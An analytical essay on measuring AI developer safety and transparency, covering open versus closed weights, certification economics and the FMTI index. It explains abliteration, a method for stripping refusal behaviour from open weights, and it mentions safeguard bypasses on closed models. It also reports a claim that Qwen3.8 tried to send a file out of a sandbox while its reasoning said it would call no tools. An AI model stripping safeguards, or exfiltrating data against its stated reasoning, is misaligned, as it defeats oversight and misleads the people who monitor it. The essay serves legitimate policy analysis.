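Filters are a more serious confounder, because Artificial Analysis leaves them out only when it tests open-weights models. If a closed model does better on the company's Safety Index, the filter may be the reason.

MLCommons tested Mistral Large and Ministral 8B on its AILuminate benchmark, with and without a filter to moderate their output. Both were graded "Fair" without the filter and "Good" with it, although the weights were the same. A decision about how to run a Mistral model could therefore raise its grade relative to other developers' models.

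Testing one model with a filter and another without one can greatly exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose an open model helps with 20% of harmful requests and a closed one with 10%, and that a filter would stop nine out of ten harmful answers from either. With the filter on both, the rates would be 2% and 1%. With the filter on the closed model only, they would be 20% and 1%, and the open model would appear to help 20 times as often instead of twice as often.

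Testing open models without filters and closed models with them is still defensible when the concern is misuse. An attacker can't remove the filter from a service that OpenAI or Anthropic runs, so 20% and 1% are the right numbers to compare for that risk.

A hospital or bank that uses an open model can't tell from the unfiltered result how safe its own service will be. If it rents the model from a cloud provider that filters requests and answers, it gets the 2% rate. If it runs the weights without a filter, it gets the 20% rate, but it could add a filter before letting anyone use the model. The most informative comparison would report two rates for each open model, one with a standard filter and one without.

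### The case for openness

People who argue that openness improves safety say that more of a model's faults will be found if many people can examine it, and that people other than the developer can fix them. This argument doesn't depend on open models doing better in tests today. A closed developer may have good reasons to investigate its own model, but outsiders have to trust that it looked hard and reported what it found. With an open model, outsiders can check for themselves, and researchers who distrust each other can repeat the same experiment on identical weights.

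One example is LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web, which the German nonprofit LAION published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel used LAION's own safety ratings to pick out suspicious entries, then compared them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so he did not have to look at the images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations confirmed about a thousand. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

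Outsiders could not have run that search on a closed developer's training data. If a closed image generator had learned from the same pictures, the public would probably not know. Publishing the weights alone would not have made the search possible, because Stable Diffusion's public weights contain no list of the images used to train the model.

Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a model's behaviour from its weights alone. In October 2026 Cohere, an AI company that competes with Alibaba, published a post about concerning behaviour in a popular open-weights model. According to SnipVote's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a diagnostic file from a closed sandbox to a storage site in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not call any external tools. A second-hand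 summary of a competitor's report is weak evidence about Qwen, and the behaviour may have an innocent explanation. But other companies can download the same weights and try to reproduce the behaviour, which they couldn't do if Alibaba ran the model only on its own servers.

Openness also helps researchers find out when in training a problem arose. Wizwand lists safety scores for Olmo 3 after each of three post-training stages. The model scored 0.895 after learning from example answers, 0.899 after learning which of two answers people prefer, and 0.876 after the last stage. That stage seems to have made the model slightly less safe. Since Ai2 publishes the data and code, an outsider could change the stage, run it again and see whether the score still drops.

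Open weights also let outsiders repair a model. Gray Swan's changelog for December 2, 2026 includes prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which Gray Swan appears to have strengthened itself. Only OpenAI could strengthen the weights of GPT-6.1 Terra in this way.

If this argument is right, openness should lead to faster improvement, and other developers should benefit by learning from the same discoveries. Neither effect would necessarily produce a correlation between openness and safety at any one time. The argument also depends on someone examining what has been released. LAION-5B had been public for about 21 months before Thiel's report, and a model that few people use may never be examined that closely.

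### Why a release is irreversible

The main reply is that a developer can't take back weights it has published. When OpenAI or Google learns of a serious flaw in a closed model, it can change the model for everyone, add a filter or switch the service off. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but every existing copy of the old one will still work. Withdrawing the LAION-5B dataset likewise didn't remove the copies people already had or change the models they had trained on it.

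Attackers can also remove an open model's safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, concludes that this is probably possible for every open-weights model, so releasing one could be catastrophically irreversible. It warns particularly about "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse without retraining it.

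Abliteration works on the long lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent a model's internal state as it processes text. The attacker runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averages the vectors for each. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction *r* that is associated with refusing. The attacker then removes the part of each internal vector *h* that lies along that direction:

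$$h' = h-(r\cdot h)\,r$$

Here *r* · *h* measures how far *h* points in the refusal direction. After the change this value is always zero, so the model loses much of the signal that would have led it to refuse but keeps most of its other abilities. The attacker can build the change into the weights and share them, so later users need no technical skill to benefit.

This limits what a refusal test can show about an open model. Inkling 2 Small's 3.6% applies to the model as Thinking Machines released it, not to what a competent attacker could get from it after removing the refusals. According to CTC West Point's article, a model's capability limits how much it could help, while its guardrails and disposition determine what it shares. Once the guardrails are gone, a weak model that used to comply often may be less dangerous than a strong one that used to refuse almost everything. The article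 therefore recommends testing how well a model resists abliteration before its developer releases the weights.

Defenders of openness have two good answers. First, closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed, as FAR.AI's cheap attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed, although the developers of those models can at least improve the safeguards afterwards. Second, a release should be judged by the risk it adds, which is small if attackers can already download an equally capable model. The second answer is persuasive for Olmo or Apertus, but much less so for a model more capable than anything else available.

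Releasing a model's weights creates most of the risk of irreversible misuse, while releasing its data and code provides much of the opportunity for scrutiny. The Openness Index adds both kinds of release together in one score. If a developer has already decided to publish its weights, publishing the data and code as well gives outsiders much more to examine and most attackers little extra. The exceptions are data that is itself dangerous or illegal, as some of LAION-5B's links were, and code that would help someone train a more capable model.

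## Whether safer developers are the ones that disclose

Among the seven companies that have both an FMTI score and a safety grade, those that disclosed more tended to get better grades. This could be a selection effect, with safer developers choosing to disclose more. Economists studying the same kind of choice in other markets have found that voluntary certificates sometimes attract the better sellers and sometimes the worse ones.

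### When a certificate separates safe from unsafe

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a diploma could signal a worker's productivity even if the worker learned nothing useful while earning it. Employers can't see in advance who is productive. If studying is easier for productive workers, they may find a diploma worth the effort while the others don't, and employers can then treat it as a sign of productivity.

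The same reasoning applies to a safety certificate. Suppose customers will pay $20 million for a model from a developer they believe is safe, and $10 million for one from a developer they believe is unsafe. A certificate costs a safe developer $4 million, because it mostly has to write up what it already does. It costs an unsafe developer $15 million, because it has to hire a testing team first. The safe developer makes 20 − 4 = $16 million with the certificate and $10 million without it. The unsafe developer would make 20 − 15 = $5 million with the certificate, so it does without and takes the $10 million. If *R* is what a developer gains from looking safe (here $10 million), the certificate separates the two groups completely when

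$$c_{\text{safe}} < R < c_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Now suppose the certifier starts to accept paperwork instead of testing, which lowers the unsafe developer's cost. Assume that half of all developers are unsafe and that customers pay according to the chance that a certified developer is safe.

| Cost to an unsafe developer | Unsafe developers that get certified | Price for a certified developer's model | Chance that a certified developer is safe |
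|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | None | $20 million | 100% |
| $8 million | One in four | $18 million | 80% |
| $3 million | All | $15 million | 50% |

If the certificate costs an unsafe developer $8 million, some unsafe developers buy it, which lowers the price that customers will pay certified developers. Once that price falls to $18 million, an unsafe developer makes $10 million with or without the certificate, so no more of them buy it. If the certificate costs them only $3 million, all of them buy it, and a certified developer is no more likely to be safe than one picked at random. Safe developers still have to pay $4 million for the certificate, because a developer without it would look unsafe. They make $11 million each, compared with the $15 million they would have made if the certificate had never existed.

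On this theory, what an indicator covers matters less than which companies can easily satisfy it. Publishing a model's water use could be a sign of safety if only careful companies kept such records, while publishing a risk policy could be worthless as a sign if any company can write one quickly.

### TRUSTe and untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to display to visitors, and Microsoft and eBay used it. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether the seal went to trustworthy sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites and gave each web form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

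A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

$$P(\text{seal}\mid\text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal}\mid\text{untrustworthy})$$

Edelman tested this on about half a million popular websites, for TRUSTe and for a stricter competitor called BBBOnLine.

| Websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
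| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Only 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it. The result held after Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and type of address. It also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple pages can. BBBOnLine's better result is less certain because it depends on only three untrustworthy sites. A random group of 287 sites would contain three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time.

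Bad sites could get certified because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what advertising software it could bundle with its downloads. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered free gifts, and an address registered there received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants to assess themselves, and it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

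Lax rules would explain why the seal failed to identify trustworthy sites, but not why sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. One possible reason is that untrustworthy sites had more to gain from it. Suppose the seal costs $8,000 a year, about TRUSTe's top fee. A well-known shop that customers already trust might gain $5,000 of business from the seal, while an obscure site that resells email addresses might gain $20,000, so only the obscure site would buy it.

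TRUSTe's membership also became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and less reputable sites later profited from it. The figures are based on past members' recent conduct, so they show how the membership changed rather than how any one site's behavior did.

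TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version appeared, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true even if the seal was uninformative, since a site can improve its privacy policy and still send as much junk mail as before. TRUSTe could also object that it certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware. Edelman argues that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Readers who take a transparency score as a sign of safety make a similar inference.

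### OHSAS 18001 and workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. To be certified, a workplace had to adopt certain procedures but didn't need a low injury rate. The certificate could therefore have been as uninformative as TRUSTe's seal.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested whether certified workplaces were safer by combining certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from a company that sells certification, an earlier version of the study used the names, addresses and dates for just over 1,300 certifications, supplied by ten certification bodies. The injury figures came from a survey of nearly 230,000 workplaces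 a year. Private employers must answer it by law, so a workplace couldn't make itself look safe by declining to report.

Safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate. Each additional injury or illness lowered the odds that a workplace would become certified within two years by 21%, and each case serious enough to cause lost work time lowered them by 36%.

The researchers then asked whether certification itself made workplaces safer. As Toffel explains in BSI's *Prioritizing people*, they paired each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how injuries changed at both. This comparison is called difference-in-differences:

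$$\text{effect} = (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{certified}} - (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{uncertified}}$$

If injuries fell from 10 to 7 a year at a certified workplace and from 10 to 9 at the uncertified workplace paired with it, the estimated effect of certification would be −3 − (−1) = −2, or two fewer injuries a year. Subtracting the second change removes any improvement that would have happened anyway. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. A buyer who saw the certificate could expect a safer workplace for both reasons.

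Danish evidence supports the idea that safer workplaces are more likely to get certified, but not that they become safer after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001* compared certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. The certified group's risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years afterwards. The certified workplaces may always have been safer, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit.

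The same standard can also attract less safe firms. LRQA mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which firms that sought certification had higher accident rates than those that didn't. Firms in dangerous industries may have more reason to want a certificate, for example because their customers insist on one. If so, a buyer would need to compare certified firms with others in the same industry.

Even where certified workplaces are safer on average, some are no safer than uncertified ones. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of Danish workplaces, found a small group of certified workplaces that put considerably less effort into safety than uncertified ones did.

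### Why the schemes attracted different applicants

TRUSTe's fees don't explain why it did worse than BBBOnLine, which charged nearly as much, up to $7,000 a year. Good and bad applicants pay the same fee, so it can't separate them unless they gain different amounts from certification. BBBOnLine applied about three dozen privacy rules and required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. A site with many angry customers would have found the complaints requirement much harder to meet than a reputable site would.

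OHSAS 18001 also required a workplace to operate a safety system, not just describe one, and to have an outside body certify it. A well-run factory that already records its accidents and trains its staff has most of such a system in place, while a chaotic one has to build it. The certified procedures were also closely related to the outcome buyers cared about, since finding hazards can prevent injuries, whereas TRUSTe's rules on privacy policies had little to do with spyware.

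Strict checks limit how many sites a certifier can approve. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates in total, and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants. TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites in January 2006. A certifier funded by fees has a reason to prefer TRUSTe's approach, at least until the public stops trusting the seal.

### When silence is bad news

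Disclosing a fact differs from buying a certificate because customers may draw conclusions from a company's silence. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that, under certain conditions, these conclusions would lead sellers to reveal even unflattering facts voluntarily.

Suppose five developers have taken the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know the five scores, but not which developer got which. Each developer can publish its true score or say nothing, and wants customers to think its score is as high as possible.

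If nobody publishes, customers expect 50 from every developer, so those with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers have 50, 30 and 10, and expect the average, 30. The developer with 50 now publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and everyone can work out that the last one scored 10. Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on several assumptions:

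- Publishing is free. If it cost a developer the equivalent of 15 points, the one with 30 would stay silent, because publishing would raise customers' estimate only from 20 to 30.
- Developers can't lie about their scores or choose an easier test.
- Customers know that every developer has a score. If some developers never took the test, silence could mean ignorance instead of a bad result.
- Customers agree on which results are better. They would probably agree about a refusal rate, but not about the mix of subjects in a model's training data.
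- Customers notice silence and are suspicious enough of it.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last assumption in an experiment. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and another, the receiver, had to respond. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this correctly on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do.

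If customers in the example above kept expecting 50 from every silent developer, the unravelling would stop after the first step, and the developers with 30 and 10 would have no reason to publish. AI customers may be in a similar position, because they rarely get the feedback that would teach them to be suspicious of silence. For example, a bank that buys a model from a developer with no published risk tests will seldom learn how the model would have scored.

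In the 2025 transparency index, only four of thirteen companies published the results of risk tests when they released their models, so complete unravelling has clearly not happened. But if the developers with good results are the ones that publish, publication would still be a favourable sign.

### Who discloses in the 2025 index

Companies can also avoid being scored. Ten of the 23 companies that the FMTI team contacted have no score for 2025. Wan and colleagues report that Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, and that 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it wasn't an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit firms that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

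Staying silent did not hurt these companies in the ranking, because the index leaves them out instead of placing them last. There is also little evidence that their models are the least safe. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, but Microsoft's larger Phi 3.5 model earned a "Very Good" from MLCommons in 2024.

Among the thirteen companies with scores, the four that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 points, while the other nine average 29. In the signalling model's terms, these four have more to gain from disclosure, whether or not their models are safer, because their customers want documentation.

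The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the six whose reports the FMTI team wrote average 25. Much of this gap again comes from the four business-focused companies, all of which wrote their own. Without them, the first average falls to 36. Anthropic, which didn't write its own report, scored 46, more than Google, OpenAI or Meta, which did. Writing a report probably helps, but companies willing to write one may also have been more open to begin with.

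Five of the companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. Their scores run from 31 to 46, in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, each will disclose only enough to avoid a particularly low rank. A safe developer would have no reason to disclose more than a less safe one, and the differences between their scores would reveal little about safety. Anthropic's and Meta's transparency scores are only 15 points apart, but their overall safety grades in the winter of 2025 were C+ and D.

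This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Five companies picked at random would all land in the index's middle group of seven only 1.6% of the time, but the researchers could have noticed many other patterns in the same scores. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so a low rank evidently doesn't worry every company. In the team's own summary, Stanford HAI attributes differences in transparency mainly to each company's priorities rather than to industry-wide incentives, which is hard to reconcile with this reading. Both could be true if incentives keep the largest companies in the middle while the priorities of the others push them to the extremes.

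The history of the index is harder to reconcile with the idea that disclosure reflects a lasting commitment to safety. Six companies appear in every edition. In 2023 their order, from most to least transparent, was Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Amazon. In 2025 it was AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The rank correlation between the two is −0.66. Six companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the indicators changed between the two editions, but a score that measured a stable trait should have produced similar rankings. Some of the change reflects a real difference in what companies disclosed. Meta, for example, published no technical report for Llama 4.

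### Whether disclosure costs an unsafe developer more

FMTI scores could separate safe developers from unsafe ones in the way Spence described only if disclosure hurt the unsafe ones more. The table sorts the 100 indicators by what a company risks when it discloses them. The sorting is a matter of judgement, especially for the last two groups.

| Indicators | Number | Main cost of disclosure | Higher for an unsafe developer? |
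|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, computing power and other inputs | 34 | Lawsuits, help to competitors | No |
| Usage and impact | 12 | Commercial secrets | Mostly no |
| Descriptions of the model, its release, policies and procedures | 44 | Staff time, some commercial secrets | Slightly, if it has to create the policies first |
| Risk and mitigation results, outside testing, incidents | 10 | Embarrassment, lost sales | Yes, if people read the results |

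The indicators on inputs may even lower the scores of the leading developers, which have the most to lose if competitors learn how they train their models. Lawsuits are a risk for careful developers too. Anthropic, which has the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index, paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

Companies can earn many other points by doing little more than deciding to publish. In 2024, when the FMTI team first asked companies for reports, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This information accounted for roughly half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. The companies had withheld facts that they could release within a few months, so their earlier low scores had little to do with how safe their models were.

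The ten indicators in the last row are more promising. They cover the results of risk tests, evidence that mitigations work, the code outsiders need to repeat both, the names of outside evaluators, bug bounties, legal protection for researchers, and security and misuse incidents. A developer with a flawed model has more to fear from meeting each indicator. For instance, it would pay out more in bounties, and legal protection would encourage more people to look for faults.

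The safety grades partly fit the explanation that safer developers disclose more. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two best grades, and both published risk results and evidence on their mitigations. Google has the third-best grade and published neither at release. But Anthropic and OpenAI also have large safety staffs and attract a lot of public attention, either of which could lead a company to publish more even if its model were no safer.

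FMTI gives the same point for publishing bad results as for publishing good ones, so a developer's incentive to publish depends partly on how customers use the index. If customers read the published results, a developer with bad ones will lose sales by publishing them. It therefore has a reason to stay silent, and the point becomes a sign of safety. If customers look only at the total score, the same developer gains a point by publishing and loses nothing.

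## Whether being scored changes what developers do

Even if safer developers are the ones that disclose, an index could also make the others safer. Wan and colleagues describe their own index, FMTI, both as an instrument for studying AI companies and as a mechanism for shaping them. For a score to change how a model behaves, five things normally have to happen:

1. The index publishes its scores.
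2. Customers, journalists or regulators notice them.
3. Those readers put pressure on companies that scored badly.
4. The companies disclose more.
5. The companies change how they build, test or protect their models.

Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. If each of the last four had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would succeed about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Increased disclosure by companies is therefore only weak evidence that their models improved.

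Scores can also change what a company does without press coverage. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) expect their index to work partly by giving companies concrete targets and by giving more influence to employees who already want transparency. They admit that it is notoriously hard to establish why a company changed, since companies rarely give their reasons.

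The best evidence they cite on this point concerns Ranking Digital Rights, whose 2018 index scored 26 technology and telecoms companies on free expression and privacy. Kogen read the organization's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index clearly had an influence. Interviews like these can show that people used a ranking in their arguments, but not what their companies would have done without it. Studies of other industries provide better evidence of that, because they compare firms that were scored or certified with firms that weren't.

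### Restaurant hygiene grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants before, but few diners had known the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used the change to study several steps of the sequence at once.

Customers noticed the cards, and revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, but fell by 1% at those with a C. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003. More generous inspectors could explain some of that rise, but restaurants now had a clear financial reason to clean their kitchens.

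Jin and Leslie also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the cards had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They found that the fall was not fully explained by diners switching from dirty restaurants to clean ones, which could have reduced illness without any kitchen getting cleaner. Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) reported that the decrease lasted through 2000, but this was not an independent check because Jin and Leslie were both among the researchers.

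The study became a standard example of how disclosure can protect the public, but its main health result has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected more hospital data, added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law, and no longer found the 20% fall. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, and as it faded, illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

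Suppose Los Angeles normally has 100 admissions a month, the outbreak raises the number to 125, and it returns to 100 after the grades appear. If admissions in the rest of California stay level throughout, someone comparing the two regions would conclude that the grades cut admissions by 20%, even though they had no effect.

Ho and colleagues re-examined illness, so their result doesn't refute the evidence that diners responded to the cards or that inspection scores rose. It shows that both can happen without a detectable effect on illness, which the scheme was supposed to reduce. Restaurants are also a favourable case for scoring, because the inspectors looked at the kitchens themselves rather than the owners' written accounts of them.

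### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions figures that US factories must report to the government.

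King and Lenox found that members polluted more than comparable non-members and did not improve faster after the programme began. Pollution was falling across the industry, so members could truthfully advertise cleaner factories, but so could non-members. As the study's title suggests, the programme lacked explicit penalties, so a company could enjoy a member's reputation without doing the work.

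Results were better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. It requires an organization to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and keep records, but doesn't limit how much the organization may pollute. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities with large air emissions in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005). Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's past pollution, legal compliance record and decision to seek certification.

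That last adjustment depends on statistical assumptions, since nobody assigned the certificates at random. Some certified firms comply only on paper, so an average improvement doesn't mean every certificate reflects real work. Still, the result agrees with the American study of OHSAS 18001, which found 20% fewer injuries after certification.

The "weak sword" in the title is the requirement for outside audits. Auditors check a certified facility and can withdraw the certificate, but the public doesn't see what they find. Responsible Care had no such requirement in the years that King and Lenox studied.

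| Scheme | What it assesses | Who sees the result | Cost of a bad result | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene grades | Conditions in the kitchen | Every customer, at the door | Lost revenue | Higher inspection scores, disputed effect on illness |
| Responsible Care | Members' adoption of codes | Mainly the trade association | Little or none | No faster fall in pollution |
| ISO 14001 | Management system | Buyers see the certificate but not the audit | Loss of the certificate | Larger fall in pollution |
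| FMTI | Published information | Anyone who looks up the index | A low rank | More disclosure in 2024, effect on safety unknown |

These schemes suggest that scoring works better when someone checks the work and a bad result costs money. Diners also had a personal interest in hygiene, because poor hygiene could make them ill. Few buyers suffer from their suppliers' air pollution, but some large manufacturers, including Ford and General Motors, told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001, which gave the suppliers a commercial reason to get certified. Three schemes are too few to separate these influences, and restaurants, factories and AI laboratories differ in many other ways.

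Unlike a restaurant's grade, an FMTI score isn't posted where customers will see it before they buy, and a low one carries no penalty beyond embarrassment. FMTI also gives the same score to readers who want different things. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026), Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a disclosure should help a particular reader make a particular decision. A benchmark result may be useful to a researcher or customer but will mean little to most investors. Both writers have an interest in the subject through their ties to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes recommendations on disclosure. Their point still helps explain why a restaurant's B could affect sales more than a developer's 41 out of 100.

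### What companies disclosed in 2024

The second edition of FMTI, in May 2024, is the clearest example of an index changing what AI companies disclose. Fourteen developers filed reports, which together led to 233 new pieces of public information, an average of 16.6 indicators per company. This added 14.2 points to the average score.

Some companies disclosed a great deal. AI21 Labs released its first model card for Jurassic-2. The company Writer reported that it had trained its model for 74 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. OpenAI's only change was to explain that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

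The FMTI team's request almost certainly caused many of these disclosures, since companies made them in reports the team had asked for. The influence of the earlier public scores is less clear. If low scores in 2023 had pushed companies to disclose more, the eight developers scored that year should have been well ahead of the six newcomers in 2024, but they led by only one point. The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers could have learned from the first edition. Developers that release their models' weights also tend to score higher, and they made up three of the six newcomers and three of the eight returning developers. Still, the small gap suggests that being asked for a report mattered more than having been scored before.

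Some developers also told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Others said they already gave customers more information than they could release to the public. For those developers, a higher score may mean only that more people can read what business customers already knew.

Relatively little of the new information was about safety. The largest share concerned the people who prepare training data, and several companies merely clarified that they hadn't used outside workers. Of the eight returning developers, only AI21 Labs gained any points for disclosures about mitigations. The eight did gain an average of 2.25 points on the seven risk indicators, but describing a risk is easier than testing for it. Twelve of the fourteen developers described their model's risks, while only five published tests for unintentional harms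 such as bias, and only four for deliberate misuse.

### Whether the pressure lasted

In 2025 Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The indicators had changed for all nine companies that the team scored in both years. The other seven gained an average of 1.6 points because of large rises at IBM and Writer, though their median change was a loss of 5. Stricter questions alone therefore can't explain why Meta and Mistral fell so far.

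Changes in how Mistral was assessed explain part of its fall. It stopped writing its own report, and the team scored a closed model instead of an open one. Neither change applies to Meta, which wrote its own report and published its model's weights in both years. Meta lost points in all three domains of the index: 8 upstream, 13 on the model and 8 downstream.

Other companies also stopped disclosing information they had once published. OpenAI described in its GPT-4 documentation how human reviewers and automated classifiers enforced its usage policy, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. For o3, Wan and colleagues found little more than a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if the request may break the rules. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model, but none of these for its 2025 model.

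Companies also became less willing to take part, and the number that wrote their own reports fell from fourteen to seven. Those that responded often explained why they withheld information. Google, for example, declined to say how much computing power it had used because competitors could combine that figure with others to work out its methods. Anthropic, whose report the index team wrote, called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Any pressure the index put on these companies was weaker than the pressure from competitors and copyright lawyers.

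The pressure may be stronger when it comes from business customers. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which sell mainly to other businesses, gained 41 and 27 points across all three editions. The other four companies with three scores (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta) lost an average of 6 points. IBM and Writer, the only companies whose scores rose between 2024 and 2025, also sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues cite IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives.

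There are two other explanations for this pattern. AI21 Labs and Amazon had the lowest scores of the six in 2023, so they had the most easy points left to earn. And business customers may have wanted documentation, in which case the developers would have made the same changes without the index.

### Follow-through on voluntary commitments

Governments have tried a similar approach by asking companies to make public promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, covering areas such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched public evidence up to the end of 2024 for signs that each company had done what it promised.

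The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple had the lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen had published nothing that earned a point in that category. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but many earned those points automatically because they didn't make models that generate sound or images.

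A company can score low without having broken its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything, and it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. High scores are just as hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation.

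The study by Wang and colleagues also has no baseline from before the companies made their commitments, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. They recommend that companies report what they did because of a commitment, as distinct from what they would have done anyway.

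FMTI may have had some effect on weight security. In 2025, eight of the thirteen companies it scored described how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of those disclosures. But only six companies appear in both studies, and only two of them, IBM and Meta, had no points for weight security in the earlier one. Their 2025 scores imply that only IBM has since earned the point. IBM may have improved its security or only described measures it already had.

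In its July 2026 review, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Yet in the institute's own index, the overall grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by less than 0.1 on a scale with a maximum of 4.3, and Meta's rose. The grades average many practices, so improvements elsewhere may have offset the weaker pledges, but a company that looked only at its grade would have had little reason to keep its pledge.

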